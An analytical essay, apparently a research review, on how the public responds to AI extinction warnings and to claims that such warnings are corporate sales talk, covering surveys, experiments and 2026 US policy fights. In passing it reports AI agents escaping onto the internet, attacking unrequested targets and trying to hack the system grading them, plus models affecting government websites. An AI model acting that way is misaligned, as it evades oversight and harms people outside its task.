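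The three messages about children got similar scores, while one low-scoring message pulled down the average for mental health. In that message, a speaker said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People picked the other mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Three messages are a small sample for judging a theme, and better-written extinction messages might also have scored higher.

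The ranking is relative, so it can't show how much any message would change a person's mind. Even if every message made people more likely to act, one would still come last. The survey also didn't record whether anyone acted. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The theme people find most compelling may therefore not be the one that leads the most people to contact a legislator.

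Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings performed poorly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. The results for weapons of mass destruction also count somewhat against the first reason, since those messages were about mass death and still did better than messages about inequality. Those results do fit the third reason, because weapons are familiar.

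The researchers say early warnings about extinction moved them to action, so their advice to lead with other dangers goes against their own experience. They hope that laws against present harms will also help with catastrophic ones. A law passed after a teenager's suicide, for example, could require safety testing and independent audits of every powerful system. They accept that legislators might only set age limits for chatbots.

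### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

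Each participant read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

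The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Warnings about extinction therefore have an effect, even though extinction may be the least compelling subject when people compare it with others, as they did in the MaxDiff ranking.

The results on distraction are less consistent. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. In the larger third experiment, the perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Perceptions of how likely the immediate harms were, and of AI's ability to cause them, either rose or stayed the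 same. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the website LessWrong, calls the distraction claim "simply" untrue, which is a little too strong given the second experiment.

Whatever participants read, they thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two about equally for how much they would matter if they happened, so they mainly doubted that extinction was likely.

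Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately after people read a few headlines. But critics who say that extinction warnings distract from present harms are often concerned with other effects, such as how legislators spend their time or which research gets funding. Stories about extinction could also push stories about biased hiring software off the front page even if no reader became less worried about bias. The experiments also didn't vary who gave the warning, so they can't show whether attributing it to an executive would have weakened it.

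### An hour at Harvard

Five headlines are a much weaker case for extinction risk than a book or a lecture. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

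Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys in a way that let the researchers match their answers. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies could proceed largely without outside interference. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate after the event, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

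Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their typical estimate of the risk was about 50 percent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. People who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey, and others may have felt some pressure to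 agree with it, even anonymously. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk.

Soares wasn't selling an AI product, but he was selling a book and co-wrote the study, so someone inclined to source discounting could discount him too. The event shows that an independent campaigner can persuade some newcomers in a sympathetic audience, but it doesn't show whether an executive would have persuaded more or fewer of them.

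### AI as one grievance among many

Trippenbach and colleagues also have a broader explanation for why people respond to messages about jobs and children. They argue that most people see AI as part of a "grievance complex", a group of social and economic changes that have made their lives less secure. Richer people tend to trust institutions because the system works for them, and they like AI because they see it as part of that system. People who feel that the system works against them expect AI to do the same. On this account, distrust of AI companies is largely an extension of an older distrust of the rich and powerful.

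Their evidence includes a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. It covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Forty-two percent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. Lower-income people were more worried about AI's effects. Yet respondents ranked AI itself below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, which is consistent with AI worrying them mainly as part of something larger.

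Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) similarly argues that American voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system "already rigged for the elite". Seventy-nine percent of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested statements about AI on voters, and the statement that AI was helping to "install a rich and powerful elite" was one of the two with the highest net agreement. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created, and 31 percent disagreed.

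The wording of some poll questions made one answer easier to give. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that in response to a Blue Rose question, nearly 60 percent preferred government help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for technology companies to innovate. But the second option specified that the companies might profit while eliminating American jobs, so many people who feel no general grievance would still choose the first.

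A group the Seismic Foundation calls "World Guardians" also fits the theory badly. These people are richer than average and don't think their jobs are especially vulnerable, so under the theory they should trust the system and like AI. Instead, they tend to mistrust AI developers, and 60 percent think there is too little regulation, the highest share of any group the researchers identified. They worry about climate change and the use of AI in warfare. Grievance may explain the views of Dennis, who expects his paycheck to shrink, much better than those of an affluent retiree who worries about the world.

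If people distrust AI executives for belonging to an elite, as the theory holds, they may distrust a Harvard professor or a government scientist for the same reason. Replacing Altman with a professor as the messenger would then help less than the research on self-interest suggests.

### The missing trial

No published experiment seems to have given people the same AI warning from a company executive, an academic and a government official. Such a trial would be fairly easy to design, but a good one would need many participants.

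Researchers would first ask participants how much they trust AI companies, universities and the government. They would then wait a few weeks before the experiment, so that these questions didn't make people suspicious of the speakers. Participants would then read the same short warning about losing control of AI, attributed to the head of an AI company, a university scientist with no industry funding, a government safety official or no one. A comparison group would read about something unrelated.

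Other participants would read a benefit claim from the same speakers. People who are cynical about motives should discount both of the executive's messages. If they dismiss his promise but believe his warning, they are treating the warning as an admission against his own interest. The main comparison should use invented speakers, with well-known ones added separately, so that opinions of Musk aren't confused with opinions of executives.

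The trial should also vary what the executive stands to gain. Half the readers of his warning would learn that he supports a law that would cost his own company a great deal, and the other half that he supports one that would mainly burden smaller rivals. If people reason as Eagly, Wood and Chaiken described, the first version should be much more persuasive. If it isn't, the readers are either full cynics or aren't thinking about his interests.

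Researchers would need to measure belief in the danger separately from support for rules, since the Engagious participants supported rules without being convinced of the danger. They should also ask people to rank AI among other issues and give them a chance to act, for example by messaging their representative. A second survey two months later would show whether the effects disappear, as they did in Battiston and colleagues' study, or people forget who gave the warning and come to believe it.

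The sample would have to be large because differences between speakers are likely to be small. If about half of participants support slowing AI development, researchers would need about 2,450 people per speaker to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point difference between two speakers. Testing whether that difference is 4 points larger among the more distrustful half of participants would take about four times as many people, or 9,800 per speaker. With three speakers, the survey would need more than 29,000 people, over twice as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed, before adding any comparison group or benefit claims.

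## The argument that warnings of catastrophe are sales talk

Some people take an executive's warning about AI for advertising, and writers on the left and the right have published arguments for that view since ChatGPT's first months. They argue that talk of extinction makes AI products look powerful, attracts money, draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, and encourages rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. They conclude that the public should discount the warnings.

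Bristow and colleagues collected an unusually full list of these benefits from the industry's critics. Warnings can help companies recruit, since working on something that could end the world sounds important. News organizations gain too, because extinction makes a dramatic story and people tend to think pessimists are intelligent and optimists are naive. An academic with no ties to any company may therefore help the industry by accident. Some of the critics want campaigners to admit that companies benefit "regardless of the validity" of the concern, which is a much weaker claim than saying the concern is false.

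### Power and money

The Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) appeared in the same week as the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. The columnist, Brian Merchant, asked why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, kept telling the public that he was "a little bit scared" of his own product. Merchant answered that fear would attract two kinds of customer to OpenAI. Curious people would try a service that "might unravel the world", and corporate managers, who mattered more, would buy it for fear of falling behind their competitors. The historian David Noble had found that the fear of falling behind drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

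Merchant's point about managers fits warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction. If a machine can do the work of half a company's clerks, it threatens the clerks but saves the company money. A warning that the machine might kill everyone offers the buyer no such saving, only a reason to infer that the machine is very capable. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" but thinks executives have largely moved on from warning about extinction to warning about unemployment. One would expect that shift if warnings about job losses sell better, although Altman and Pachocki were still writing about catastrophic risk in 2026.

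Some direct evidence of exaggeration comes from "system cards", which AI companies publish to describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines an alarming story about GPT-4 that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have retold. The version in OpenAI's own system card is nearly the same, and it leaves out the prompts and interventions of the people who were steering the model. Readers would naturally think that GPT-4 had done more by itself than it had. The omission made the product look more powerful, though it doesn't show that OpenAI meant to advertise.

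The companies with the most to sell should have talked about extinction if doing so sold AI, but most played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called such fear overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI models, compared the technology to a microwave oven in 2023. Critics can reply that these companies were already rich and famous, whereas a new laboratory had to persuade investors that it was building something extraordinary. That is plausible, but it limits the argument to a few companies, mainly in their early years.

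Some warnings also cost the company money. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make a model called Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which thinks executives call AI dangerous partly to avoid regulation, opens its criticism with this announcement. A company that withholds a product gives up sales, so this is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. But investors also learned that Anthropic had a model too powerful to put on general sale, which may have impressed some of them more than a launch.

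It is hard to judge companies' sincerity from what they say, because honest and cynical executives would say much the same things. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) points out that almost every version of the companies' pitch "sounds suspicious". People who hear that today's AI will transform their lives may think of their own unimpressive experience with it, and people who hear that future AI will be far more powerful ask why the companies are racing to build it. Merchant thought a truly worried company wouldn't have put its model into a search engine used by huge numbers of people. Altman answered that early release let OpenAI make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low".

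Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the warnings "doom trolling" and wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, which explain the benefits, justify the costs and promise not to cause a catastrophe. Speaking as a computer scientist, he assures readers that developers can build very useful AI without moving toward catastrophe. If he's right, the warnings are needless even when they are sincere. Otherwise, an executive who took his advice would be hiding a danger from the public. His case therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, which can't be determined from the companies' marketing.

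### Harms that AI already causes

The Markup's *Apocalypse Not* (2024) illustrates the argument's third premise with two systems that The Markup had investigated and found unfair. Los Angeles used software to score people who needed subsidized housing, and Wisconsin used it to predict which pupils would drop out of school. The article complains that powerful people in technology ignore such cases and ask everyone else "to train our attention on fantasy". The linguist Emily Bender makes the same charge in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she accuses the companies of drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Technology leaders told the BBC that they were only warning of an inevitable future and that safety was a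 priority now and later.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful, and decided to call for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies also want to avoid regulation, but try to do so by talking about many possible future risks. One weakness of the comparison is that uncertain evidence gives legislators a reason to wait, whereas a warning that a product might kill everyone gives them a reason to act. The AI companies' tactic would work only if legislators regulated imaginary future systems and left existing ones alone.

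*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) presents the most developed academic version of this argument. It starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, in which newspapers exaggerate a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn some group as a threat to society, experts propose remedies, and the authorities impose controls that often outlast the panic. The group is usually marginal, and the outrage distracts people from deeper problems.

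Luccioni and LaCroix call the panic about AI "inverted" because the people spreading it lead or invest in the companies that make the technology, and because its target is an imaginary, extremely capable version of their own software. They also argue that protesters make things worse when they attack "AI" as a single powerful enemy, since this repeats the companies' own picture of it. Posters at demonstrations show killer robots alongside surveillance cameras and figures on water use, although these concern very different technologies.

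Their most useful example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They object that calling the agents "rogue" made a company's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology. A court shouldn't excuse OpenAI on the grounds that its software behaved unexpectedly. But the incident also supports the campaigners' worry that companies can't reliably control the agents they build.

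Calling the fear a moral panic also assumes part of what Luccioni and LaCroix need to prove. They define a panic as requiring outrage that "far exceeds objective harms", so nobody can know whether this fear qualifies without first knowing how large the danger is. They also acknowledge in their introduction that some of the field's most revered researchers have warned of existential risk, which doesn't fit well with their claim that the industry's elite is spreading the fear.

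The evidence that extinction talk crowds out other concerns is weak. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent effect of this kind on individual readers. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that New York State, San Francisco and Thailand have temporarily halted data center construction, and that people have protested against AI development in India, Britain and France. These events followed years of warnings about extinction, and they show that the public still cares about electricity, water and work. They don't refute the premise, because opposition might have been stronger without the warnings, and officials or research funders might still have neglected discrimination by software.

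Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, makes a related complaint about the critics. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 essay in which he faults progressive academics for denouncing the harms of technology in public and then studying whichever new invention is most hyped, often before it is widely used. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his word "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the seller's exaggerations as dangers, to fears about AI. Starting from present harm is sensible for most research, since many hyped inventions never amount to much, but it is poorly suited to a danger like extinction, which might do no visible harm until it was too late to study.

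### Rules that large companies can afford

The fourth premise has supporters with very different politics. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thought the fear would lead to licensing requirements that would "crush innovation", but he supported what he called "thoughtful regulation" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

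Two years later the charge came from the White House. David Sacks, then President Trump's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge and stressed what he had in common with Vice President JD Vance. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company too (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks repeated the charge in the dispute over the 2026 slowdown proposals.

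In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode agrees with Sacks that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules the companies get to write. But he wants more regulation. He thinks the companies' preferred laws would permit surveillance and environmental damage while hindering smaller and foreign competitors. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute instead holds that warnings keep regulators away. Both accounts could be true if companies wanted strict rules for future systems and none for the products they sell now, which is one of the strategies that Bristow and colleagues describe.

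The accusers have financial interests too. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and Ng has founded and invested in AI businesses. A listener who ignores Amodei because he profits from AI should be equally wary of Sacks and Ng, and judge the laws on their merits instead.

Whether a safety law favors large companies depends heavily on which companies it covers. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would spend half. If the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing and every covered company pays less than 1 percent. Luccioni and LaCroix write that licensing and similar measures "may" favor established laboratories, depending on how the measures are designed.

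The companies have supported some regulation and opposed some. In May 2023, Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI, the kind of rule Ng feared. In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025, a month before Sacks's post, Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

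OpenAI's opposition to the 2024 bill is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had spent the previous year frightening legislators into passing such laws. The opposition doesn't disprove the capture charge, though, because the company may have wanted a softer law or a federal one that it could help write. The charge against Anthropic is weaker on this evidence, since SB 53 mostly exempts the startups that Sacks said he was defending. Those startups could still lose indirectly if large developers raised prices to cover their compliance costs. Anthropic might also benefit from rules that it already follows and its competitors don't.

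### Whether a speaker's interest makes a warning false

Even if companies gained in all four ways, AI could still be dangerous, just as fire is dangerous even though people who sell fire extinguishers profit from the fear of it.

The worry about keeping intelligent machines under control is also much older than AI companies. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine more intelligent than people could design still better ones. He was hopeful about such a machine, but said it would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI can't have invented the fear to sell ChatGPT, which didn't exist until 2022. A cynic could still answer that Altman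 was preparing to raise money in 2015, and that salespeople often use old ideas.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses an even older history against the warnings, arguing that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines are borrowing from stories their audiences already know. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story. This borrowing may explain why the warnings sound familiar, but it doesn't help decide whether they are true, because novelists also imagined atomic bombs and flights to the Moon before engineers achieved either.

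Many of the people who warn about extinction have little or nothing to gain from AI sales. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio was a university professor when he signed the extinction statement. Such people may still want grants, attention or influence, but those motives exist on both sides of most scientific arguments. To discount everyone who warns, a critic would have to show that the independent scientists had merely picked up the companies' message. That would be difficult, because the companies' founders took much of that message from earlier researchers.

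The critics' argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) discuss words that have both a technical and an everyday meaning. Engineers say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces false text, while the public may imagine a mind with experiences. Companies benefit from the everyday meaning and can fall back on the technical one if anyone objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "strategic" even when the speakers are sincere, because companies and investors reward the language regardless of intent. Similarly, Amodei could sincerely fear a catastrophe while working in an industry where such talk is good for business.

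According to Bristow and colleagues, much of the dispute comes from a disagreement about probability. People who worry about extinction generally think that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while their critics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This disagreement also affects how much each side trusts the other's good faith. Someone who is already sure that the danger is negligible has to explain why executives keep mentioning it, and marketing is the obvious explanation. In such cases, the sales-talk argument follows from the belief that the danger is negligible, so it can't also be evidence for that belief.

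The premises therefore support only the conclusion that the public has good reason to give executives' warnings little weight as testimony, particularly when the speaker offers no evidence and loses nothing by giving the warning. The independent warnings, the behavior of the models and the technical arguments need to be judged separately.

### Critics who think AI weak and critics who think it powerful

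People who accuse AI companies of fearmongering often disagree about the technology itself. Some think it is weak and oversold. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) includes Bender, the writer Cory Doctorow and several left-wing American magazines in this group. Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and *The Nation* compared its knowledge to a calculator's. Bender co-wrote the 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", which produce likely sequences of words without knowing what they mean.

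If these critics are right, Marta the pharmacist is also right to expect no cure, and there is little reason to worry about losing control of AI. But their view has become very hard to defend. Kagan-Kans thinks it may have been reasonable in 2023, when chatbots were closer to toys, but AI has improved enormously since then. What a system can do also doesn't depend on whether it "understands" language, since a program that broke into a hospital's computers would do the same damage whether or not it knew what a hospital was.

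Other critics think AI is powerful and in the wrong hands. Kagan-Kans names Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns of AI's dangers, as the main exception on the American left. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents authors and other plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, is another such critic. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls scenarios about rogue machines "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they don't lead to realistic policies. Yet in 2024 he predicted that failed alignment, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want, was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malevolent machine. He now thinks that prediction is starting to come true, and he calls it plausible that an AI system could hack its way out of its container.

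Butterick could accept nearly every premise of the sales-talk argument and still want strict controls on AI. So could Priya, the accountant who thinks AI works but gives no weight to what executives say. Between the belief that AI is weak and distrust of its owners, only the first directly undercuts concern about severe risk. Critics who distrust the owners of a powerful technology have an extra reason to worry about it. Sacks and Ng expect powerful AI to do a great deal of good and mainly fear that regulation will get in its way, so they belong in neither group.

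A third position accepts rapid progress in AI without accepting the industry's story about what will follow. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a new research nonprofit, sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organizations need to change.

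Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives see AI's power but overlook the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing the development of AI's capabilities. People with the opposite outlook see the obstacles and try to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. Two of them had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a world-changing technology like electricity or the internet, not a separate species.

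Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Executives promise that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and skeptics reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptics about the delay but ask how to make the trials faster, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers. Their description is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay allowed for the time experiments take. Still, they show that someone can doubt the companies' timetable without thinking AI is useless.

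They take a similar approach to danger. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Because they expect very capable models to be widely available, they want society to become more resilient and treat alignment as only one of several defenses. Slow institutions give less protection against some dangers than others, since a criminal needs nobody's approval to use a system that a hospital may take ten years to adopt.

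Kapoor and colleagues agree with many risk-focused campaigners that AI needs serious precautions, but disagree with them about the remedy. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so defending the sincerity of chief executives wouldn't answer it.

### How often ordinary people make the argument

Professional critics may care more about executives' motives than other people do. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* offers some evidence from 2023. The research organization asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and why. It sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

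| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The list contains no theme about the motives of the signatories or the companies. It includes a theme that only two people mentioned, so the researchers would probably have listed distrust if more than a handful had raised it. Many people instead doubted AI's abilities. Between about 22 and 35 percent said AI wasn't a threat yet, wasn't capable of harm or would stay under control, depending on how much those answers overlapped. One complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably.

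The question may have discouraged people from mentioning motives. The statement names no company and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which invites people to say that those are worse. At least one respondent also gave distrust of companies as a reason for caution. This person was hopeful about AI's benefits but wrote that social media had gone wrong because technology giants weren't accountable for what they had made. The sample came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and the researchers didn't weight it to match the population.

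Motives came up much more often in interviews that YouGov conducted in April 2026. An AI interviewer asked 1,184 American adults what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then asked follow-up questions based on their answers. Thirty-two percent discussed corporate responsibility and trust, a theme that included the profit motive and developers' intentions. Twenty percent discussed long-term existential risk, and 19 percent discussed regulation and power. Those who raised existential risk mentioned it nearly six times on average, in conversations of at most 12 turns.

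The increase since 2023 doesn't show that cynicism has grown. YouGov asked people to imagine speaking to company leaders, which made them think about companies, while Rethink Priorities asked about a statement on extinction. YouGov's sample also wasn't nationally representative, and people who strongly dislike AI may have stayed away because taking part meant chatting with an AI interviewer.

People can also question companies' motives without dismissing a warning because of them. None of YouGov's published comments describes extinction as a marketing story. A woman aged 25 to 34 wanted strict government rules and a global watchdog, and she wanted the companies kept out because she thought profits would influence their decisions. An older woman said that she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine, but that it was already writing its own code. She didn't want "the likes of Elon Musk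 and Altman" deciding how her government should act. Both women sound more like Butterick than like Doctorow.

Written answers and interviews are good for discovering which reasons people think of by themselves and how they combine them. They are much less reliable for measuring how common a reason is, because the result depends on the question, the sample and how researchers sort the answers. Rethink Priorities warns that people may also give a respectable reason for an opinion they hold for some other reason. And someone who never mentions motives might readily agree that the warnings are sales talk once a pollster suggests it. When Verasight suggested that the companies' proposed rules mainly served the companies, many people agreed. To learn how many people dismiss the danger because they think the warnings serve the companies, pollsters would have to ask why they think executives warn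 about extinction, and then whether they think the executives are right.

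## What happened in American politics in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower AI development, and a poll reported that month asked voters whether AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers. Industry donors and AI safety campaigners spent tens of millions of dollars before the midterm elections in November. These events show distrust affecting politics outside surveys and experiments, but they are harder to interpret because prices, party loyalty and opinions of President Trump also affected what voters and legislators did.

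### The call for a slowdown

The first call came on September 12, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

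He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first.

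*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Altman later said that by "pacing" he didn't mean stopping.

The White House was hostile. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the replies in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter whose editor, Shakeel Hashim, favors regulation. Trump wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". Sacks told Amodei and Altman to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they didn't, he said, people would know the call was another attempt at regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Vice President Vance said anyone building Frankenstein should stop building it before asking the government for rules.

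Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had made the same accusation in August, so he wasn't responding only to the details of the plan. But his challenge was a reasonable test of sincerity, because a company loses nothing by asking for a law until the law passes, but loses sales to its competitors if it slows down alone.

Critics on the left also distrusted Amodei, and wanted more regulation as a result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei believes what he says but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Karpf's main objection is to the evaluators, whom Anthropic would admit by choice, whereas banks admit supervisors because the government forces them to. Karpf argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn would eventually apply for jobs there, and that if they earned as much, the money would come from Anthropic's investors.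 Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, and would rather see the Federal Trade Commission hold AI companies liable for harm. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Sacks and Karpf both accused Anthropic of acting in its own interest, but they reached opposite conclusions about regulation. Their shared distrust of the company can't explain the difference. Sacks already thought regulation would hold back a valuable industry, and Karpf already thought the industry needed a regulator with real power.

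Members of Congress were similarly divided. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", while Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that nobody could trust billionaires to make decisions about safety. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that even officials who liked AI wanted its leaders to talk less. Some lawmakers complained that executives alternated between predicting prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance.

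Anthropic had also annoyed the administration. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September but didn't mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on October 8, and one official accused it of "hiding the ball". Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies as soon as it finished its reviews. The dispute gave these officials a specific reason for distrust that most voters would never have heard about.

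### Amodei's proposed law

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. According to VandeHei and Allen, the plan would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would allow the government to block training or releases. Amodei still considered a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

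Sacks again called it regulatory capture. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the rules' fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that those costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses were adopting. Axios had reported the same worry in July, when several AI leaders were proposing certification for new models.

VandeHei and Allen answer that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that anyone can download and alter. This is a reason to regulate small models, but it doesn't make compliance cheaper for the firms that build them. A better answer would be to exempt small developers, as California's SB 53 mostly does.

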